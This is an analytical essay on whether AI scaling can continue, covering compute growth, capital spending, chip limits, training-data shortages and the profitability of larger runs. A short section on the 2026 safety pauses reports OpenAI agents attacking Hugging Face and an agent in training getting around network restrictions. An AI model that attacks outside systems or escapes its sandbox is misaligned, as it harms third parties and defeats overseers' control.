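The two companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. The starting point seems sound, since Epoch AI's September estimates show that the two companies had 2.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about 18 per cent of the 16 million that were probably in operation worldwide. Together with Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the five leading developers had 6.1 million, or 38 per cent. If the capacity of all five outgrew the world's at the same relative rate, their share would reach 80 per cent in a little over two and a half years.

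The result is more sensitive to the growth of the world's compute. Epoch AI expects total compute to grow two- to threefold a year if spending keeps rising by 70 per cent a year and chips become 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Multiplied together, those rates imply that the amount of compute the industry adds each year grows only 2.2-fold annually, and that the total eventually grows at the same rate.

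| Yearly growth of the world's compute | Time for a 20% share to double | Time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 2.2-fold | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |

Once the leading developers use nearly all the available compute, their share can barely rise, so their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that for the total to keep growing fourfold a year, spending would have to more than double every year from about $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling each year would take spending to $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8 per cent of current world output. If chips improve by only 30 per cent a year, spending would have to triple each year. Growth like this is plausible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy first.

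The large data-centre companies could spend $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to a Bank of America estimate cited in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That is about 60 per cent more than the four companies' forecasts for 2026, well short of a doubling. It is also about $163 billion more than their businesses would bring in. Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* reports that Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to raise its spending from $88 billion to $278 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*.

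Finance.ua also reports that the combined cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon was about negative $45 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down from positive $36 billion a year earlier. Reported figures for Amazon's negative cash flow range from $7.6 billion to $33.5 billion. Companies can borrow to cover such gaps for a while, but they will find it much harder to double their spending year after year if they have to borrow for most of it.

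*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the hardware for one frontier run would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030 if costs kept rising at the recent rate. It calls the first figure borderline and the second unrealistic unless AI has transformed the economy. If spending then levelled off, the compute of a training system would still grow, but only as fast as chips improve, about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years.

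A commenter on the essay expects 1.56-fold growth, because chip factories would keep expanding and chipmakers would have to accept lower profit margins. That shortens the 22 years to about 17, which is still very slow compared with this decade. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the largest clusters will cost only about $200 billion in 2030. If that is right, developers could afford to keep up the recent pace for longer.

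### Will chips keep getting better?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that even the improvement in chips will stall. His *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) applies this to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) summarizes his case: progress runs into physical limits, especially the difficulty of moving data to and from memory. Nearly all computers keep their memory separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic, so faster circuits help little if they spend most of their time waiting for data. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck.

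Recent gains also came partly from using numbers with fewer bits, which developers can't keep doing indefinitely because a number needs at least one bit. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and switching to 4-bit numbers might double the speed again. Epoch AI's power forecast for 2030 counted on one of these doublings.

Chips have nevertheless kept improving without relying on lower precision. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a cluster of H100s cost about $45,000 for every 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, while Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, cost about $22,000. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 1.4-fold a year over two years, in line with the long-term trend. This is evidence that progress has not already stalled, though one generation can't prove that the trend will last.

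Dan Fu, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at Together AI, replied to Dettmers within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his view that developers greatly underuse their chips, and that designing hardware and software together could make AI ten times as efficient. Together AI sells computing services, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. But chips do run well below their theoretical speed. Forecasters commonly assume that pretraining uses about 40 per cent of that speed, and Denain and Wu assume only 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning.

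If pretraining uses 40 per cent of the chips' capacity, using all of it would make pretraining 2.5 times as fast, which is less than the leading developers gained from a single year of adding compute. Reinforcement learning has more room for improvement. Fu's argument is a good reason not to expect progress to stop soon, but the gains from using existing chips better will also run out eventually. If chips then stopped improving, spending would have to quadruple each year, instead of tripling, for compute to keep growing fourfold.

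### What slower growth would do to progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in compute would delay AI's abilities. It measures those abilities by METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. If compute for both grows at the same rate, slower growth reduces progress in two ways, and the result is

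future growth of the horizon = past growth of the horizon × (future growth of compute / past growth of compute)

Growth here means the logarithmic rate. Suppose compute has quadrupled every year while the time horizon has doubled every seven months. If compute then only doubles every year, its logarithmic growth rate halves, so the horizon takes 14 months to double.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecast, as journalists reported it in 2025, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. The slowdown would delay the point at which AI agents complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years, because agents reach that standard later, after more years of slow growth.

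The model's main weakness is that compute and the time horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so anything else that grew steadily then, such as the number of researchers, could explain part of the rise in the time horizon. To test the model, the team compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods were nearly constant. After they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, a common slope explained about 91 per cent of the remaining variation. However, most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models.

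The model also assumes that compute, not researchers' time, limits the search for better methods. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware. If AI agents find ways to learn more from each experiment, the delay will be shorter than the model implies. In any case, a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects that if compute growth dropped sharply by 2029, progress would not obviously slow until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to make full use of new hardware.

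### The safety pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Axios reported in August and September that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release and had delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got around network restrictions, and OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

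A gap in the largest training runs of 2026 would therefore be poor evidence of an economic limit. Capital spending at the four large companies rose 22 per cent from the second quarter to the third, while some of the pauses were in force, which suggests that investors were still paying for compute.

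## How much does a shortage of data bring the limit forward?

Companies can build more chip factories and power stations, but there is only one internet, as the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has remarked. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at about 3 per cent a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. Under Chinchilla's law, the best number of training tokens grows roughly as the square root of compute, so fourfold growth in compute doubles the need for text every year. A developer becomes data-bound when it runs out of useful text before it runs out of chips or money.

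As a rough rule, any method or source that doubles the useful supply of text delays the shortage by about a year. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, as it might once spending levels off, the delay would be about four years.

### How much text is there?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared the supply of text with the size of training datasets. These datasets then held up to 2 trillion words and had been doubling in size about every 16 months. Developers preferred high-quality text from books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. The researchers estimated how much text exists in digitized books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed that these sources would make up 30 to 50 per cent of a high-quality dataset. This gave a stock of about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year. They expected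 training datasets to match that stock between 2023 and 2027, most likely in 2024. They expected lower-quality text to last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

A revised version in 2024 moved the most likely date to 2028, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, gives two main reasons. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated books and papers, which made the estimate of high-quality text about five times as large. They had also found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss of quality, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together, these changes raise the original estimate of about 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, close to the new central estimate of 300 trillion, which has a 90 per cent interval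 of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The new stock is about 30 times the old one, or almost five doublings, so the four-year delay is roughly what the rule predicts.

To project the size of future datasets, the revision gives equal weight to two forecasts. One extends past growth. The other starts from the compute C that developers are likely to have and works out the best number of tokens:

D = √(20C / 6)

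At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the rule for training compute implies that a run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP would use up the stock of some 400 trillion tokens.

Developers will run out of text sooner if they train smaller models on more of it to save on inference. A run with five times the usual number of tokens per parameter needs √5 (about 2.2) times as much text for the same compute, which brings the shortage forward by a year. Epoch AI expected the shortage in 2025 at a hundred times the usual ratio. The date therefore depends on developers' commercial plans as well as the amount of text.

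Outsiders know little about the datasets behind current frontier models. The largest disclosed dataset that Villalobos and colleagues mention is Llama 3's, with 15 trillion tokens. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4's, but a balanced run with the estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have used about 13 trillion. Fourfold yearly growth would bring training runs to 4 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. By the formula above, a balanced run of that size needs 115 trillion tokens, and one with five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters needs about 260 trillion. A balanced run with a tenth of the compute needs only 37 trillion. Leading developers could therefore be almost at the central estimate already, or about three years away from it.

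### What another pass is worth

The simplest response to a shortage is to use the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much this helps. They reasoned that a model has already learned part of what a text contains when it meets the text a second time, so each further pass adds less. In their formula the gain shrinks by a constant fraction with every repeat. Adding up the gains gives the effective data, which is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

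D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R\* sets how quickly the gain from repeating fades. Its fitted value is 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before. D′ replaces D in Chinchilla's formula, where the data penalty is inversely proportional to D′ to the power 0.353.

| Passes | Effective data | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text | Data penalty that remains | The same, if all the text were fresh |
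|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 85% | 63% | 61% |
| 40 | 15.2 × U | 8% | 38% | 27% |
| Unlimited | 16.4 × U | 0% | 37% | 0% |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. In the largest direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times, and its final loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of a model of the same size trained on 178 billion unique tokens. Going from four passes to forty multiplies the compute by ten but the effective data by only about four.

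The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the gain from several passes, so multiplying it by four would count that gain twice and delay the predicted shortage by two years.

### Overfitting and stronger regularisation

The formula also doesn't account for the harm that extra passes can do through overfitting, where a model memorizes accidental details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs and removed most of those runs before fitting the formula.

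Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, include overfitting explicitly. Repeated tokens count as fully as fresh ones in their law, but the loss also contains a penalty, which in its simplest form is

P · R · N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P measures how prone a training recipe is to overfitting. The penalty is largest when a big model repeats a small dataset many times. The team fitted the law to hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes. A more detailed version of the law showed that each repeat did more damage than the last.

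In a test with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the best model under the older law would have 950 million parameters and train for seven passes over the data. Under the new law, it would have 2.2 billion parameters and train for three passes. The larger model's loss was about 0.09 lower.

The disagreement arises partly because Muennighoff and colleagues took the other constants in their formula from a fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. With those constants, the formula explains only 71 per cent of the variation in loss among Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass models. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants, the figure rose to 99 per cent and the two analyses agreed. The table's value for forty passes is therefore doubtful, but direct experiments also support the result for four passes.

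Developers can reduce overfitting by regularisation, meaning any change to training that discourages memorising. A common method is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text and assumed unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of passes over the data for each. With up to about 30 times as much weight decay, larger models again did better than smaller ones, and the loss fell with model size towards a projected floor of 3.43.

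They lowered that floor by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat 3.43. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match what this method would achieve in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large models. By the doubling rule, that much extra text is worth 2.4 years. A single small model trained to imitate eight others kept 83 per cent of the improvement, so users don't have to run all eight, though the developer still has to train them.

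Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting coefficient, P, by about 70 per cent but raised the loss of models that saw each text only once. It is worth using only when compute is plentiful relative to text.

### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion models initially seemed to gain far more from repeated text. They learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens, using the text on both sides, and each pass hides different tokens, so the model gets a new exercise from the same text. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. They estimated R\* at about 500 for diffusion models, compared with 15 for ordinary ones. By the formula, a hundred passes would be worth 91 passes of fresh text for diffusion models and 16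 for ordinary ones. On 100 million tokens, the ordinary models did best after 50 passes and the diffusion models after 500.

However, both kinds of model used the usual weak weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with stronger weight decay in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. At 257 million parameters, weak weight decay gave a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. Strong weight decay lowered these to 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so they don't show that the ordinary model was better, but most of diffusion's reported advantage disappeared. The results were similar at two other sizes.

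Xu and colleagues did get some benefit from hiding tokens. They kept the ordinary model and added a second training task, predicting the next token from partly hidden text. This had about the same effect as 1.3 times the data, or four to five months by the doubling rule, but they had to process every batch twice.

### From small tests to frontier runs

None of these experiments came close to the scale of a frontier model.

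| Work | Largest model (parameters) | Most unique text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | 178 billion |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 1 billion in the fit, 5 billion in later checks | 6 billion |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 2.5 billion | 100 million |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 400 million |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million in the main tests |
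| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | about 15 trillion |

The fourfold repetition result has to be extrapolated to about 80 times as much data as it was tested on, and the main results on strong weight decay and ensembles to 75,000 times as much. Kim and colleagues predict from their fits that the saving will persist with more text, but nobody has published a test close to this size.

Compute is the bigger obstacle. Their largest model had seven parameters for every unique token and trained on the data for eight passes. Doing the same with 15 trillion unique tokens would take a model with 105 trillion parameters and about 7.6 × 10^28 FLOP, or 1,900 times the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A milder version would need less compute but would also save less data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) treats compute as effectively unbounded in the long run, since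 developers can add chips and train for longer. That is a fair approximation for medical text or a language with few speakers, where the whole dataset is small and a run takes little compute, but not for a frontier developer, whose largest expense is compute.

But frontier models may tolerate repetition better than these small ones. If the overfitting penalty depends on N/U, a model with 20 or more unique tokens per parameter should overfit much less than one with fewer than 0.25.

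### Synthetic data and model collapse

Models can also write training text. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this comes to 36.5 trillion words a year, close to their estimate of the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

If each model trains on the output of the one before, the danger is model collapse, in which rare features of human writing disappear and the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. The revised version of their paper cites experiments that found this, and others in which repeated training on synthetic text brought diminishing or negative returns. It also cites work in which mixing human and synthetic text, or using more varied training data, reduced the problem. Developers still have the old human text to mix in, so they can avoid the worst case. But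 even when a mixture does no harm, its synthetic part may add much less than new human text would.

Synthetic data helps most where a program can check it. A proof checker can reject wrong proofs, and tests can reject code that doesn't work, so the text that remains contains something the model could not reliably produce before. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned from computer-generated attempts at geometry problems. Most ordinary writing can't be checked this way. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in relatively narrow areas such as mathematics and coding.

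The cost depends on how much text the checks reject. Generating a token costs about 2N FLOP and training on it costs 6N. If the generating model is as large as the new one and a share q of its output is good enough to use, each usable token costs

2N/q + 6N

Generating and training on each usable synthetic token takes 8N of compute when every generated token is usable, a third more than training on human text. When one token in ten is usable, it takes 26N, more than four times as much as human text, and when one in a hundred is usable, it takes 206N, about 34 times as much. Synthetic data can therefore make up for a shortage of text, but the extra compute it requires depends heavily on the share of generated tokens that are usable.

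### Licensed data and data from use

Publishers can license books, archives and journals that developers could not otherwise use. Given the finding about filtered web pages, these collections are less valuable as general training text than they seemed in 2022. They are more useful for kinds of text that the web has little of, including the medical text, mathematics, high-quality code and non-English text that *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* lists as scarce.

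Paying people to write enough new text to matter at this scale would cost too much, as Gwern's example of the graduate students showed. Code is a cheaper supplement. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a dataset with Python code, the models did no worse on language tasks. They expect that doubling a dataset by adding code, then training on it for four passes, would be about as good as having eight times the original amount of unique data.

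Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens. Adding all this text could triple the raw stock but would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will get most of it, because using private messages would seriously violate people's privacy, the quality is probably lower, and rival companies hold different parts.

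AI companies also get data from the use of their own products. A user's correction, or a test result after an agent has changed some code, can contain information that was never on the web. Villalobos and colleagues think models will probably need to learn from such interactions eventually to surpass human knowledge about the real world. The supply grows with the number of users, but the developer must pay for the inference, obtain the right to use the conversations and pick out the useful ones.

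### What a data limit does to a forecast

Suppose a developer has used all the useful text in a balanced run and can now only make the model larger. The data penalty, which is 49 per cent of the reducible loss under the corrected Chinchilla fit, then stays fixed, so the same improvement takes more compute. The table applies to a dataset of any size, because the model-size and data penalties start in the same proportion.

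| Compute increase for a given improvement, with enough text | Increase for the same improvement, with text fixed |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 10-fold | 22-fold |
| 30-fold | about 530-fold |
| More than 56-fold | Out of reach |

A small further step takes hardly any more compute than before, but the compute needed soon rises steeply. The model also becomes more expensive to use. After the 22-fold increase it has 22 times as many parameters, whereas a balanced tenfold step would have made it only about three times as large. Epoch AI describes a similar pattern, in which enlarging the model alone brings gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in balanced compute before they level off.

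These figures could be too optimistic. Xu and colleagues found that a shortage of data hurts large models more than small ones, and Chinchilla's law can't represent this because it adds the penalty for a small model to the penalty for limited data. But the supply of text is unlikely to stay fixed. If compute grew fourfold a year, a developer with enough text would cut the reducible loss by 71 per cent in five years, but by only 47 per cent if its dataset never grew. If new sources and methods raised the effective data 1.4-fold a year, about fivefold over the five years, the cut would be 65 per cent. In the first year the three cases differ by only about two percentage points.

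A forecaster should therefore treat the exhaustion date as the point when progress starts to become gradually more expensive. The same table can be used to estimate the value of new text. If the last balanced run cost $1 billion, the next tenfold step would cost $10 billion with about three times as much text and $22 billion without it. The extra text would therefore be worth up to $12 billion to a developer who would otherwise pay for the larger run. When Epoch AI wrote its summary, leading companies were spending far more on compute than on data, and it expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck.

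## When does a larger training run stop paying for itself?

A developer that knows what a tenfold larger run would cost and how far it would lower the loss still has to estimate what customers would pay for the better model. Hao and Merrill do this by combining a scaling law with standard microeconomics. They treat a company that sells tokens as a monopolist that chooses how many parameters (N) and training tokens (D) to use and how many tokens (t) to sell.

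### From quality to price

Quality in their model follows a simplified scaling law:

q = min(a·N^α, b·D^β)

Here a and b measure how efficiently the training recipe uses parameters and data. Because quality is the smaller of the two terms, enlarging only the model or only the dataset does not raise it. Quality is roughly the inverse of the reducible loss, so doubling quality roughly halves that loss. With both exponents at about 0.3, quality grows as training compute to the power 0.15, so each doubling of quality takes about 100 times the compute.

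Since each customer requires a minimum quality, a better model attracts more of them, which allows the company to charge more:

p = ω·f(q) − δ·t

The term ω·f(q) is the highest price anyone would pay for a token, and δ is how much the price has to fall to sell one more. The function f depends on how customers' requirements are spread:

f(q) = (1 − q^−γ)/γ, or ln q if γ = 0

The number γ (gamma) carries most of the economic argument. The table shows how much f rises each time quality doubles.

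| γ | Quality from 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.5 | 6 | 24 | Value grows faster than quality |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Value grows in proportion to quality |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Each doubling adds the same value |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Most customers are already satisfied |

Hao and Merrill assume that value grows at most in proportion to quality, so they treat −1 as the most optimistic case. They consider 0 a reasonable default but are significantly uncertain about it.

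### Costs and the stopping point

If H is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, training and serving together cost

(6ND + 2Nt) / H

For any given model, the most profitable price lies halfway between the cost of serving a token and the highest price anyone would pay. The company's gross profit, meaning its revenue minus the cost of serving customers, is then

(ω·f(q) − 2N/H)² / 4δ

The square appears because a better model lets the company sell more tokens and charge more for each one. The company should enlarge the training run until the last dollar spent on it adds only one dollar of gross profit.

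If value is proportional to quality and serving costs are small, gross profit grows as training compute to the power 0.3, so a run ten times as large roughly doubles it. The last dollar of training breaks even when training spending reaches 30 per cent of gross profit. If a $10 billion run would bring in $40 billion of gross profit over the model's life, training spending would be 25 per cent of gross profit, so spending slightly more would still pay for itself.

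| Training cost | Gross profit | Left after training |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $32.5 billion | $27.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $40 billion | $30 billion |
| $13 billion | $43.3 billion | $30.3 billion |
| $20 billion | $49.2 billion | $29.2 billion |
| $100 billion | $79.8 billion | −$20.2 billion |

The best run costs about $13 billion. A developer that spends $20 billion ends up only about $1 billion worse off than if it had spent $13 billion. That difference would be hard to find in its accounts, but the loss from spending $100 billion would be obvious.

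With γ at 0, the best share of gross profit to spend on training is 0.3 divided by ln q. This share shrinks as models improve. With γ at −2, the best share is 60 per cent. If γ were below about −3.3, gross profit would grow faster than training spending, so there would be no stopping point.

Cheaper compute raises the amount worth spending on a training run. With proportional value, that amount grows as effective compute per dollar to the power 0.43. If chips and methods together quadruple effective compute per dollar, the company should spend about 1.8 times as much.

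### Is spending growing too fast?

Hao and Merrill do not solve for the best spending exactly. They prove upper bounds on how fast it can grow. When γ is not 0, their bound on training spending in dollars grows in proportion to

a^(−2γ/(1+αγ)) · (H/ρ)^((1−αγ)/(1+αγ))

where ρ is the ratio of training tokens to parameters. When γ is 0, they use a²H/ρ. They compare these bounds with Epoch AI's growth rates: 5-fold a year for training compute, 1.37-fold for FLOP per dollar and 3-fold for algorithmic progress. They assume that this progress improves a and b equally, which leaves ρ unchanged.

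When γ = 0, the bound grows 4.11-fold a year, so they conclude that fivefold growth is faster than a profit-maximizing company would choose. When γ = −1, they report 7.59-fold growth, although their formula gives about 8.6-fold. By their calculation, fivefold growth would be consistent with the bound if γ were about −0.77.

The comparison seems to mix units, because the bound is in dollars while the fivefold growth is in FLOP. Raffel's figure for training costs has the same problem. Dividing 5 by 1.37 to convert to dollars gives spending growth of about 3.65-fold, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training costs at 3.5-fold. Both figures are below the bound of 4.11, which reverses the finding for γ = 0. The break-even value of γ moves from −0.77 to about −0.62. These results are uncertain, because Epoch AI's interval for compute growth is four- to sixfold, or roughly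 2.9- to 4.4-fold in dollars, which includes the bound.

However, the reversal depends on another doubtful step. Epoch AI's threefold algorithmic progress means developers need a third of the compute for the same result. Hao and Merrill enter it as a threefold rise in a times b, but in their own scaling law, that rise would cut the compute needed for a given quality about 39-fold. A threefold saving corresponds to only a 1.39-fold rise in a times b, and using that figure lowers both bounds a great deal.

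The bound for γ = 0 is also loose. As γ approaches 0, the other formula tends towards 1.37-fold growth, far below the 4.11-fold growth that Hao and Merrill use at γ = 0. The last row of the table therefore uses the stopping rule directly, again leaving out serving costs.

| Yearly growth of profitable training spending | γ = 0 | γ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, as printed | 4.11-fold | 7.59-fold |
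| Upper bound, recomputed | 4.11-fold | 8.6-fold |
| Upper bound, with threefold progress as compute saved | 1.9-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Stopping rule solved directly, with the same progress | Barely above 1-fold | 1.8-fold |

Actual spending has grown about 3.5-fold a year, faster than either value in the last two rows. Hao and Merrill's conclusion therefore seems right for their model, even though they based it on an incorrect comparison. Newer hardware figures change little. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which raises the corrected bound for γ = −1 to about 3.4-fold and the direct solution to 1.9-fold.

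Hao and Merrill also consider what would happen if chips stopped improving. Fivefold growth in compute would then cost five times as much each year. That would still be too fast under their most generous bound, which they print as 4.66-fold but which should be about 4.8-fold.

This is weak evidence that developers are spending too much. The model describes how fast the best level of spending grows, but not how high that level is. A company that starts far below it can sensibly increase its spending faster than that for years, and GPT-4's $40 million training run probably cost far less than such a model could earn.

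The model also assumes a fixed market. Businesses need time to discover what a language model can do and to reorganize their work around it, so demand for a given quality can rise each year. With proportional value, market growth of about 1.6-fold a year would be enough to justify spending growth of 3.65-fold. With γ at 0, the market would have to grow almost as fast as spending.

### When data is limited

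If the company has already used all its useful text, Hao and Merrill's simplified scaling law gives a much stricter answer. A larger model would add no quality, so the best model size depends on the amount of data and on the training recipe, but no longer on the price of compute. Training spending then grows roughly as

D² / H

Doubling the useful text makes it worthwhile to train a model twice as large and spend four times as much. If the supply of text stays fixed while chips improve 1.37-fold a year, the same run gets cheaper, so profitable spending falls by 27 per cent a year. Methods that extract more from each token increase the model size and budget that are worthwhile, while methods that need fewer parameters reduce both.

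For compute to keep growing fivefold a year, the supply of useful text would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year, but the web grows only about 3 per cent a year. Hao and Merrill conclude that the current growth in compute would clearly be unprofitable if developers are already short of data.

Their simplified law exaggerates the effect of a data shortage, so that conclusion is too strong. Under Chinchilla's formula, a developer with a fixed dataset can still match the gain from a tenfold increase in compute that is balanced between model size and data, but it needs 22 times the compute. The shortage still makes scaling stop paying sooner, since a developer that would break even on the tenfold increase will lose money on a 22-fold increase that brings the same gain.

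### Rivals and falling prices

A developer can charge a high price for a better model only until a rival offers something similar, so it has to earn the gross profit in the stopping rule while it is ahead. Suppose the $40 billion in the earlier example was based on two years of steady sales, but rivals catch up after eight months and take all the remaining profit. Gross profit falls by two thirds, and the best run costs $2.7 billion instead of $13 billion.

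Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that cheap models will come close to the frontier even if the leaders keep spending more. They compare a leader whose investment grows about 3.6-fold a year with a developer that always spends $1,000. For both, better chips and methods multiply effective compute per dollar by about 3.9 each year. By their formula, the difference in loss peaks at 24 per cent of the reducible loss both developers started with, a little over three years after $1,000 was enough for a frontier model. After ten years it has shrunk to 10 per cent, because the leader has little reducible loss left to remove.

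In Hao and Merrill's terms, the same figures mean that after ten years the leader's model has about seven times the quality of the small developer's, because it has about a seventh of the reducible loss, and this ratio keeps growing. The disagreement is about whether customers pay for the absolute fall in loss or the proportional fall. The absolute difference may soon be too small to notice on a short question, but a model with far fewer errors could be worth much more on a task with hundreds of steps. When Gundlach and colleagues modelled tasks that require several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasted longer.

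Customers who only use models catch up faster than developers who train them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a user with a fixed budget can run a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. They also compared the best score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro with the best score among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens. The gap had narrowed sharply, but it has to narrow once the best models approach the test's ceiling. When they grouped models by size instead of price, the gap was constant or growing, and they call those data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether their argument holds for models trained by reinforcement learning, which can learn to do more than imitate human text.

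Open-weight models, which anyone can download, put a rough limit on how long a lead lasts. Raffel wrote in July 2026 that, according to many reports, recent open-weight models, some of which ran on modest consumer hardware, were approaching the usefulness of late-2025 closed frontier models as coding agents. That suggests a lag of roughly seven to nine months for such work. However, user reports are poor evidence that the models perform equally well on difficult tasks, and the largest open-weight models may be closer to the frontier than those that run at home.

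*The Price of Progress* found that last year's abilities quickly become cheap, while top scores still depend on expensive models. A leading developer can therefore earn good money from customers who need the best model, but it has to keep training to retain them. This cycle has become short at Anthropic, where model versions less than six months old brought in over 80 per cent of third-quarter revenue, according to its IPO prospectus as quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

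That share overstates what the newest training runs were worth. If Anthropic had released nothing new, many of those customers would have kept using the older versions, at least until a rival offered something better. Several versions can also share one base model, so a pretraining run may earn money for longer than any single product does.

Prices are falling as well. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5 while preserving the company's margins. Hao and Merrill's monopolist could charge more for a better model, but a company with rivals may have to pass much of the benefit on to its customers, which reduces what it can earn from the next run.

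### Good enough, or more and more valuable?

Raffel's argument that models may soon be good enough amounts to a claim that γ is above 0 for most uses. One of his examples comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a small fault in a user interface. Fable used a lot of time and compute to build its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better. If such tasks are typical, existing models already meet most customers' minimum quality, and a larger run brings in few new customers.

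Sam Altman takes nearly the opposite position. In his 2025 blog post *Three Observations*, which Hao and Merrill quote, he writes that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". He adds that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that lower prices lead to much more use. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

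His conclusion follows if the premise is true. Suppose intelligence rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in compute. If its value grew exponentially, say tripling with each step, spending would eventually overtake value because each step would cost ten times as much as the last. But if value grew faster than exponentially, the multiplier would keep rising and eventually pass ten. From then on, every step would be worth more than it cost, and scaling would have no economic limit.

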